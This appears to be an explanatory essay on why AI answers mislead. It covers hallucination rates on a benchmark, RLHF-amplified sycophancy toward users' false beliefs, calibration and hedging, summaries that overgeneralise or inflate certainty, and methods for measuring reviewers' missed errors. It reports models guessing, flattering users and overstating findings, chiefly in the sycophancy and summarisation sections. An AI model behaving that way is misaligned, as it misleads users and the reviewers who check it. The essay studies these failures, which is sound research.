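The hallucination rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half the model's answers are false. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The difference implies that about 12% of its answers were wrong. Since it did not get 21% of the questions right, its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, almost five times its share of wrong answers.

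The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its rate is 20/40, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it had abstained on, it gets 70 right, still gets 20 wrong, and abstains on 10, so its rate rises to 20/30, or 67%.

Hallucination rates differed widely between leading models in results from October and November 2026. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra was second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, yet it had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, which the company published in late October, put the rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high effort, while the benchmark's page lists it at 4% at medium effort. The third-lowest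 rate on that page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is so small that it must lack most of the answers. So a model that knows little can still abstain rather than guess.

Comparisons between successive models from the same developer also suggest that guessing depends heavily on choices made in training. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Google cut its rate by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. These drops are too large to be noise. Both comparisons used the older question set, so the gap between the 51% and November's 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse. The scores also don't show which training choices matter or confirm that benchmark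 incentives caused the guessing.

A low hallucination rate is not always preferable either. A cautious model that got 50% of the questions right and 2% wrong, and abstained on the rest, would have a hallucination rate of 4%, but its net score would be 48, well behind Claude Fable 5.2's 67. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead, the cautious model would score 44 and Fable about 43. Someone drafting an encyclopedia entry without time to check it might reasonably prefer the cautious model, while someone who checks everything would get more from Fable.

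Other hallucination measures may count something different. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed the hallucination figures in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra after publication, then changed them back. The final figures were 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Artificial Analysis reported 51% and 92%. Both sources show an improvement, but they give very different impressions of how often these models are wrong.

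Kalai and colleagues' proposal to build penalties into the main leaderboards has had some uptake. The overall index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to not hallucinating. That is a modest share, but developers who ignore wrong guesses now lose some ground in the ranking.

### From biased ratings to agreement

Preference tuning can also bias a model towards whatever the user already believes. Its most common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers. Suppose a user asks about the New Zealand marriage bill and adds, "it was 78, wasn't it?" One answer agrees, and the other says that the corrected count was 80. Across many such pairs, raters pick the answer that agrees 62% of the time.

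Developers train a reward model on raters' choices to give each answer a score r. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A 62% preference for the agreeing answer then corresponds to a score advantage of ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5.

Write β for the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. If the tuning works perfectly, the result is a tilted version of that model:

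π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_base(y|x) is the original probability of answer y to prompt x, and Z(x) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose β is 0.25 and the original model was evenly split between the two answers. The reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.5/0.25) = e², or about 7.4, which raises the probability of agreeing from 50% to 88%. With β = 1, the probability would rise only to 62%, the same as the raters' own preference, so the weaker penalty at β = 0.25 amplifies that preference.

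The effect also depends on how likely the original model was to give the agreeing answer. If that probability was 1%, the same tilt raises it only to about 7%. This kind of sycophancy should therefore be worst where the original model was unsure.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the general result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They count only agreement with a user's false belief as sycophancy. On a given prompt, tuning raises the probability of agreement if and only if the average of exp(r/β) is higher among the original model's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones. (They write β as a multiplier of the reward, so 0.25 here is 4 in their notation.) When the optimisation is weak, the condition is simply that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. A second theorem shows that, if the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, this happens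 if and only if the average log-odds of raters preferring agreeing answers over correcting ones is positive.

Shapira and colleagues point out that, because the average is taken over log-odds, raters can favour agreement in most comparisons without tilting the average reward towards it. Suppose there are one correcting answer and ten agreeing answers, each of the ten equally likely. Raters prefer nine of the ten to the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, perhaps because it is grotesquely flattering, only 1% of the time. The log-odds are 0.405 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so the average is slightly negative and very light tuning would reduce agreement. But heavier tuning, at β = 0.25, gives the tenth answer almost no weight and the other nine about five times their original weight. If agreement and correction were equally likely overall before tuning, agreement would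 rise to 82%. Tests of a lightly tuned model could therefore miss agreement that heavier tuning would produce.

The theorems describe an ideal case with unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, so Shapira and colleagues also tested real reward models. They took factual questions and added text from the user that either suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

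They then checked whether this tilt predicts behaviour. For each prompt, they drew several responses from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As the number of draws grew, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after RLHF tuning than before it.

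The best-of-N result is good evidence for the mechanism, because the same procedure moved behaviour in opposite directions depending on whether the reward favoured agreement or correction. But the reward favoured correction on most prompts, so the result doesn't show that preference tuning makes models more sycophantic overall. The balance will depend on the questions and the raters. The researchers also produced the responses by instructing a model to agree or to correct, and these may differ from what a model writes without such instructions.

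It is less clear why raters would favour agreement. They may find a supportive answer more pleasant, or they may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes are the main cause, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. A test would be fairly easy, since a developer would only need to give the same prompts to a second group of raters.

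They also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops tuning from increasing agreement with false beliefs. In the marriage bill example, this change subtracts 0.5 from the agreeing answer's score, which restores the even split. The correction only returns the model to where it started, so any sycophancy from pretraining remains. It also requires detecting, during training, that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees. This is manageable for a vote count but much harder when a user's belief shows only in how they frame the question.

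### Confidence after tuning

Tilting a model toward one answer can also damage its calibration. Suppose the original model's even split was accurate because each answer was right half the time in cases like this. After tuning, the model gives the favoured answer 88% of the time, though that answer is no more likely to be true than before. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts of OpenAI's GPT-4 that fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its tuning changed many things at once.

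In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to isolate the effect of sycophancy. He trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. He then tested it on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from five school and ethics subjects. To measure calibration, he grouped the answers by the model's confidence and averaged the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

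This calibration error was 0.097 in the original model and 0.103 in the sycophantic one. A difference that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.38), and accuracy barely changed, from 55.6% to 54.9%, so the results do not show the "collapse" named in the title. Sahoo calls the result directional and expects stronger training to produce a larger effect. But after he applied a standard mathematical correction to each model's probabilities, the sycophantic model had a lower calibration error than the original, 0.042 against 0.060.

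The experiment is also weak evidence that sycophancy does not affect calibration. The training had little effect on Qwen3-8B, which in a check beforehand had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. The test questions also did not include a user's opinion. A model could remain well calibrated on neutral questions and still become overconfident when a user suggests an answer, which is the situation that matters for sycophancy.

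Calibration in this sense concerns the model's probabilities, but most readers see only its wording. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) examined whether wording reflects evidence. He compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four AI models on the experts' topics. An AI annotator marked rhetorical devices and two kinds of caution. "Genuine" markers tie a claim to evidence or limit it, as in "some studies suggest". "Performed hesitancy" sounds cautious without doing either, as in a remark that a matter is complex.

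The AI essays had about 0.114 markers of performed hesitancy per sentence, twice the density in either human group. Of the AI essays, 24% ended on an open question, compared with 2.7% of the experts' essays. The AI essays contained nearly twice as many three-part parallel phrases as the experts' essays, but fewer than half as many rhetorical questions. Their use of genuine markers fell between that of the experts and the non-experts. The four models did not differ significantly from one another, but with only 12 to 31 essays each, the study could have missed all but large differences.

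Bakhshi combines these counts into a score for rhetoric that exceeds its grounding. The score is the density of rhetorical devices times the density of performed hesitancy, divided by one plus the density of genuine markers. The AI essays averaged 0.017 and the experts' essays 0.009. Genuine markers hardly affect the score, because their density ranges only from about 0.18 to 0.28 between the groups, which keeps the divisor close to 1.2. The AI essays score higher mostly because they combine more rhetoric with more performed hesitancy.

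The prompt may have contributed to that, because it told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the human authors had no such instruction. Bakhshi thinks this reduced performed hesitancy, but it could equally have produced it, since a model told to show uncertainty may just add phrases that sound uncertain. He also didn't fully check the AI annotator against human coders, and no one assessed whether the claims in the essays were true. Still, the counts suggest that a cautious phrase in AI text is a poor guide to how much evidence supports the claim. A reviewer who checks only confident-sounding sentences could miss a hedged one that is just as wrong.

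## How summaries and retrieval change the evidence

Retrieval can supply a fact that a model never learned, but the model still has to turn the retrieved document into an answer, and that step can change the evidence. Suppose someone asks an AI system whether a nasal spray helps with hay fever, and the search returns a report of a trial in which 200 adults with mild hay fever used either the spray or a placebo for eight weeks. The spray reduced symptoms modestly on average, but the 40 participants over 65 did not improve at all. The researchers conclude that the spray may help adults with mild hay fever.

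Many retrieval systems split documents into passages and pass on only those that best match the question, so the model may never receive the paragraph about older participants. If it does, it may still leave that paragraph out. Compression then removes qualifications such as "mild" and "eight weeks", which take up space and seem minor. Finally, "may help" becomes "helps", and dropping "modest" makes the tone more enthusiastic. The finished answer, "The spray reduces hay fever symptoms", cites a real trial and gets the direction of the result right, so a reviewer who checks only those two things will approve it.

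### Omissions and tone

Omissions are hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of written comments on AI summaries of patients' records. Most of the feedback was positive, but when the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. Omissions are probably more common than these comments suggest, because physicians can report only the gaps they notice. One summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" instead of "moderate", an error that could lead to the wrong treatment.

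Where a passage appears in a document can affect whether a summary includes it. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) divided each source into thirds and used numerical representations of meaning to compare each third with the summary. They counted a summary as biased towards the beginning if its similarity to the first third exceeded that to the middle third by more than 0.05. Averaged across models, 10.12% of summaries met this criterion. Some of these summaries may be good, because many texts open with their main point. The bias is riskier with research papers, which tend to discuss their limitations near the end.

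Alessa and colleagues also measured changes of tone, which they call framing changes. Their material included 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers counted any difference between the two labels as a change. On average, the labels differed in 26.42% of cases. The six models tested were mostly small or old, among them Phi-3-mini, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-3.5-turbo, so this figure may not hold for current leading models. Labelling errors also affect the figure, because a mislabelled source can look like a change of tone.

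Few of these changes turned praise into criticism or the reverse. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the paper with four models, reports such reversals in 1.6% to 4% of review summaries and less than 1% of interview summaries. The most common change in the reviews was from positive to neutral.

To test the effect on readers, the researchers then gave 70 people either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. The university and the paper both describe this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or a relative increase of about 62%. The researchers had deliberately chosen examples with extreme changes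 of tone, such as from negative to positive, so a typical summary probably has a much smaller effect. It could even make people less willing to buy, given how often the models toned praise down.

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies. One summarises each third of the document separately and gives each equal space. This stops the opening from dominating, but it also gives a third of the summary to the middle section, which may be less important. None of the remedies worked for every model and task, and some made the models less reliable in other ways.

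### From "reduced" to "reduces"

"The spray reduced symptoms in this trial" describes 200 people over eight weeks, and it remains true whatever later trials find. Changing the tense and dropping "in this trial" turns it into "The spray reduces symptoms", a claim about hay fever patients in general, including those over 65. A second trial that found no effect would count against that claim. Linguists call such a statement a generic. It doesn't specify how many patients it covers, so readers have to infer that themselves.

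Readers differ in how widely they apply generics, which state a finding without saying whom it covers. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions in different wordings to 432 people, and collected 100 responses from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics overall. Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. A specialist may therefore write "reduces" and mean something narrower than a lay reader understands.

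Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" as the best way to report a finding, and only 6% chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time, while DeepSeek mostly chose "suggests", as people did.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models broaden conclusions when they summarise. They collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it was generic, used the present tense or recommended an action. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one, first after a plain request and then after a prompt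 that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model here except Claude. Across all the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested this way, it nearly doubled the odds. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they didn't test this.

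One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original abstract reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo from its conclusion.

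Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of the full articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for physicians. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries. This is a smaller difference than the abstract's phrase "nearly five times more likely" suggests. If 30% of the expert summaries contained such a conclusion, for example, about 68% of the AI summaries would, a little over twice the share. The result might also be different if the AI summaries were compared with summaries by press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate than experts writing for other experts.

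In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch calls the study careful but recommends taking its conclusions "with a grain of salt". Some caution is justified, because Peters and Chin-Yee measured how faithfully summaries matched their sources, not whether the evidence supported the broader claim. Top medical journals also use the past tense by convention, so a switch to "reduces" may partly reflect everyday style. If ten good trials supported the nasal spray, "reduces" would be the better word. But when a model has only one trial report, that report can't justify the broader claim.

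### Certainty in newer models

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a closely related problem, changes in how certain a claim sounds. The models paraphrased 397 scientific findings or rewrote them in the style of the *New York Times*. They also paraphrased or simplified 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4-mini then judged which version in each pair sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. Its judgements matched the average human view better than a typical annotator's did. But the annotators agreed only weakly with one another, so the overall rates are more trustworthy than the judgement on any one sentence.

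When rewriting findings as news, GPT-5.4 changed the level of certainty in 46% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. Claude and Gemini mostly made the findings sound more certain, but GPT-5.4 made them sound more certain in 15% of cases and less certain in 31%. News style accounts for some of the change, since journalists favour strong verbs. Human-written news versions of the same findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases, although the journalists were not working under the same instructions. News style does not explain the changes in plain paraphrasing, where the five models tested changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings.

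Changes can also build up when a model repeatedly paraphrases its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For the scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase.

The two studies differ on whether lowering the temperature helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend low temperatures for important summaries. Belem and colleagues found that certainty changed more often at temperature 0 than at 1, and that it mostly increased. Since the models and measures differ, both results may be right, but lowering the temperature is not a dependable fix. Specific instructions look somewhat more promising than a general request for accuracy. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning,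 add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, changes in certainty in the news task fell from 64% to 42%, and increases and decreases became roughly equal in number. This removes most of the bias towards greater certainty, but readers still can't tell from a single summary whether its certainty matches the source.

### Retrieving state media

A faithful summary of a slanted source is slanted too. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, using state media articles they had extracted from web corpora used for pretraining. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with government-controlled outlets. They asked four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, in English and in the languages of the countries involved. The models had to choose which country each territory belonged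 to, answering from memory, with retrieved Wikipedia articles or with retrieved state media articles.

In one version of the test, a question in Russian about Crimea would retrieve only articles from Russian outlets, and a question in Ukrainian only articles from Ukrainian ones. Russian state media say Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media say Russia annexed it. Li and colleagues compared how often answers in the language of the country that controls a territory matched a Wikipedia-based reference with how often answers in the other claimants' languages did. If the rates were 80% and 40%, the relative gap would be 100%. With English-language articles from each country's outlets, the gap exceeded 100% for Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. The gap was smaller with articles in the countries' own languages. The English articles, which governments aim at foreign readers, may be more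 slanted, or models may follow English sources more readily. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

Pooling articles from all the claimants made answers more consistent across languages for every model, but it also produced the lowest agreement with the reference. Retrieving state media reduced agreement in 8 of 16 settings and increased it in 2, while retrieving Wikipedia increased it in 7 of 8. Li and colleagues treat this agreement as factuality, but Wikipedia has a built-in advantage when it also supplies the reference answers. When two governments claim the same land, the most informative answer would often describe both claims, but the test did not allow such answers.

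The conditions were also extreme, since an ordinary search would return other sources alongside state media. The test comes closest to real use in languages where one government's outlets produce much of the available news. All four models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and Li and colleagues have not yet repeated the experiment with newer ones.

### Correct answers that narrow knowledge

The ICML paper *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) argues that even correct answers can narrow knowledge. Mathematicians have at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers. When the researchers asked leading models for a proof ten times, they got only Euclid's. Each answer was correct, but a student who relied on these models would not learn that other methods exist.

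Kirsten and colleagues call the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that a model offers its epistemic diversity. If A is the set of valid answers and A′ the set that the model gives, coverage is

coverage = |A ∩ A′| / |A|

Their argument for coverage comes from philosophy of science. People understand a subject better when they can compare explanations, and research communities with varied approaches are more likely to notice their blind spots. If a widely used model always gives the same example, it directs a whole population's attention to that example, even if every user gets a good answer.

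When models were asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, they named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. This figure understates their range, because if each answer features one person, 100 answers can cover at most 10% of a list of 1,000 names. In a fairer test, models were asked ten times to write about someone in a given profession, and they averaged between 1.9 and 4 different names out of a possible ten. Every model produced more valid names when asked for alternatives, so users can get some of the missing knowledge if they think to ask for it.

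Models' factual claims may also be becoming more diverse. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compares 27 models on 155 topics and reports that the diversity of their claims has risen substantially over three years. Retrieval can increase it further, although larger models' claims were less diverse than those of smaller models.

One objection to more diverse answers is that readers often need a single clear one. Someone revising for an exam tomorrow is better off with one short proof than with ten, and a patient deciding whether to buy a nasal spray does not want a survey of the literature. Kirsten and colleagues accept this and do not argue that models should always maximise diversity. They are more concerned about people who are learning or exploring, and about the combined effect of millions of identical answers. That effect is plausible, but textbooks also repeat Euclid's proof, so showing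 that AI makes things worse would require a comparison with what people would otherwise read. The need for clarity also does not justify dropping qualifications, since an answer like "The spray reduced symptoms in one eight-week trial, but not in people over 65" is still clear.

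## How researchers measure missed errors

If a reviewer approves the sentence "The spray reduces hay fever symptoms" and it is wrong, the approved text looks the same as if it were correct. To count missed errors, researchers need ground truth, an independently established answer they can score each judgement against. To show that an AI's help caused a miss, they also need to know what the reviewer would have decided without it. Everyday work rarely provides either, so most of the evidence comes from experiments.

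### Study designs

The most common design is the judge-advisor experiment, which psychologists first used to study advice between people. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. A participant reads a profile of someone, makes a yes-or-no prediction about them and rates their own confidence on a seven-point scale. The participant then sees an AI's prediction with an explanation. To check that they read the explanation, they have to pick out the features it mentioned. Finally, they predict again and rate their confidence again.

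When the same person answers a question before and after seeing the AI's advice, researchers can see which answers changed. Some people would change their minds on a second look anyway, so a strict test also needs a group that answers twice without advice. Answering first may also affect how people respond to the advice, because they may defend an answer they have committed to. A reviewer at work usually reads the AI's text before forming a view.

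Researchers don't need a first answer from participants if they compare people who have AI help with people who don't. If they assign people to the two groups at random, the help is the likely cause of any difference too large to be chance. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, for example, participants classified patterns of dark and light cells. On the pattern for which a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations, participants who had its help made errors 32% to 35% of the time, compared with 4% for those who didn't. This kind of comparison measures an average effect, but it can't show which individual answers the AI changed. The groups must also be the same in every respect other than AI help. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) report that unaided raters at first looked too accurate on one dataset because about seven of them voted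 on each question, compared with only about three aided raters.

In a planted-error test, researchers insert known mistakes into a text and count how many the reviewers find. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) does this with AI reviewers of research manuscripts. One mistake changes a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in one place but not in the results, and another changes "performs comparably to prior methods" to a claim of beating them all. Because the researchers know where every mistake is, they can directly calculate the share that reviewers catch. They also need to count flags on correct passages, and to show that AI help causes misses, they need a comparison group working without AI.

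Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports an audit of 50 contradictions that a language model had written into papers. Human raters judged that 34% did not fit the neighbouring sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that omissions are particularly hard to identify, so a test with only altered numbers would probably overstate how many mistakes people catch.

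Logs of real work show how qualified reviewers handle naturally occurring errors when mistakes have real consequences. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examines how clinicians changed AI drafts of their notes. They often revised names, medication doses and details of tests, which suggests that some drafts were wrong. But they also turned paragraphs into lists and moved text between sections, so an edit doesn't prove that the draft contained an error. An unedited sentence is even harder to interpret, since it may be correct or contain a mistake that nobody noticed. Researchers can find missed errors in logs only if someone later checks the approved notes against an independent source, such as a recording of the consultation. Even then, logs are weak evidence of what caused the misses, because clinicians may, for instance, use the AI more for simple cases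 or check its drafts less carefully on busy days.

### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's, but many of those answers can be ones people would have given without the AI. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. People's own answers matched the AI's in about two thirds of cases, so agreement would have been high even if everyone had ignored the advice.

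The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer, so it leaves out cases where the two agreed from the start. Someone who disagrees with the AI on 30 questions out of 100 and switches on 9 of them has a switch rate of 30%, although their final agreement is 79%. Which cases researchers count can reverse a result. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people who saw correct advice from the start agreed with it more often than people who saw it after answering alone. But when the researchers also counted first answers that already matched the AI's, agreement was higher among those who had answered alone first.

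For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

If a reviewer first estimates 50, the AI says 80 and the reviewer settles on 65, the weight is 15/30, or 0.5. (A review of reliance measures, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, prints this fraction upside down.)

Neither the switch rate nor the weight of advice reflects whether the advice was right, so a single switch rate mixes helpful changes with harmful ones. Berger and colleagues therefore split the disagreements by who was right. People switched only 34% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong, and they kept their own answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

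Two measures from Shi and colleagues apply the same split to accuracy and do not require a first answer:

q0 = P(person correct | AI wrong)

q1 = P(person correct | AI right)

When the task is to judge an AI's claims, q0 is the catch rate and q1 is the share of correct claims that the reviewer accepts. If the AI is right with probability a, the reviewer's overall accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − a) · q0 + a · q1

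For an AI that is right 80% of the time, q1 counts four times as much as q0, so a modest rise in q1 can hide a large fall in q0.

A low q0 doesn't by itself show that the AI misled anyone. In the face-matching study with early and late advice, about 26% of first answers matched the AI's wrong prediction before participants saw it. Researchers disagree about whether such cases count as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis explain that one common definition includes a person who starts and ends with the same wrong answer as the AI, while another excludes this case because the advice changed nothing. Two studies with identical data could therefore report different rates of over-reliance.

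### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer may have a low catch rate because they can't tell wrong claims from right ones, or because they are reluctant to flag anything. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each claim arouses some suspicion, and that the reviewer flags the claim if the suspicion passes a threshold. It also assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for right claims and another for wrong claims, with the same width but a higher average for wrong claims.

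Let H be the share of wrong claims that the reviewer flags and F the share of right claims that the reviewer flags. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the reviewer can't tell wrong claims from right ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag.

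Suppose a reviewer checks 100 claims, of which 20 are wrong, first without help and then, on a comparable set, with an AI assistant.

| | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged (H, equal to q0) | 55% | 30% |
| Right claims flagged (F, equal to 1 − q1) | 30% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 67% | 78% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Criterion, c | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Wrong claims approved, out of 20 | 9 | 14 |

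The unaided accuracy is 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.67. Since z(0.55) is 0.126 and z(0.30) is −0.524, d′ is 0.65 and c is 0.20. With the assistant, accuracy rises by 11 percentage points while the catch rate nearly halves. The reviewer becomes slightly better at telling wrong claims from right ones, but much more willing to accept both. Accuracy is a poor guide here because someone who approved all 100 claims without reading them would score 80%.

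Whether the assistant helps depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. It leads to 5 more missed errors and 16 fewer needless flags, so it does harm overall if a missed error is more than 3.2 times as serious as a needless flag. If a missed error counts for 4 points and a needless flag for 1, the unaided reviewer's mistakes total 9 × 4 + 24 = 60 points and the aided reviewer's total 14 × 4 + 8 = 64. Moving the aided reviewer's threshold to the midpoint, with sensitivity unchanged, would lower the total to about 56. Most of those points would come from limited sensitivity, which no change of threshold can fix. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a similar separation. It compares people with an ideally rational decision-maker and separates losses caused by relying too much or too little on advice from those caused by failing to tell good advice from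 bad.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern in a randomised experiment. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, and gave them advice from GPT-5.1 on listings chosen so that it was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with an explanation for each. The second group was more accurate (66.9% against 61.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). The extra information mostly made people agree with the AI more, since these rates imply that d′ rose only from about 0.31 to 0.38, while c rose from about 0.31 to 0.56.

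The fall in overriding is less certain than the rise in accuracy. Behaviour on trials with wrong advice did not differ significantly across the four groups (p = 0.22), partly because those trials made up only a quarter of the total. All participants received some AI advice, so the experiment compares ways of presenting it and doesn't show how people would have done alone.

The sign of c can mean opposite things in different studies, depending on which response each study treats as positive. Berger and colleagues measure acceptance of correct advice, so a positive c in their analysis means a tendency to reject the AI's advice. When the positive response is flagging an error, a positive c means a tendency to accept the AI's output.

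### When errors are rare

In the example, 20% of claims were wrong. If 50% were wrong, the same flagging rates would give an accuracy of 62.5% unaided and 60% aided, so the assistant would appear to do harm. Aided accuracy falls below unaided accuracy once about 44% of claims are wrong. An experimenter can therefore change the apparent benefit of an AI assistant just by choosing how many errors to include.

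In practice, the flagging rates would probably change too. If only 2 claims in 100 were wrong, the unaided reviewer would flag about one of them along with 29 correct ones. After a few dozen false alarms, a sensible reviewer would start flagging less.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested how people respond to such changes. In one experiment, 78 people looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same person, with an AI's prediction on screen. Each person completed three blocks of 40 pairs, in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs showed different people. Nobody told them these proportions. The AI made three mistakes in every block, so its error rate stayed the same.

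Accuracy did not differ significantly between the blocks, but the signal-detection analysis showed that participants had little or no bias in the balanced block and a considerable bias towards "match" in the other two. High accuracy is easier to reach when mismatches are rare. In the 5% block, answering "match" every time would score 95%, better than the AI's 92.5%. More participants beat the AI in that block (29) than in the balanced one (13), but this may have little to do with their skill at comparing faces.

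The result is quite uncertain because the 5% block contained only two mismatched pairs and the 10% block only four. The blocks also used different faces, so one unusually easy or difficult pair could have changed the results considerably. Testing more people would not solve this, since they would all see the same few pairs. However, *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) also found that people missed a larger share of the cases they were looking for when those cases were rarer. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of these cases at a prevalence of 10%, and combining more people's judgements did not reduce the misses.

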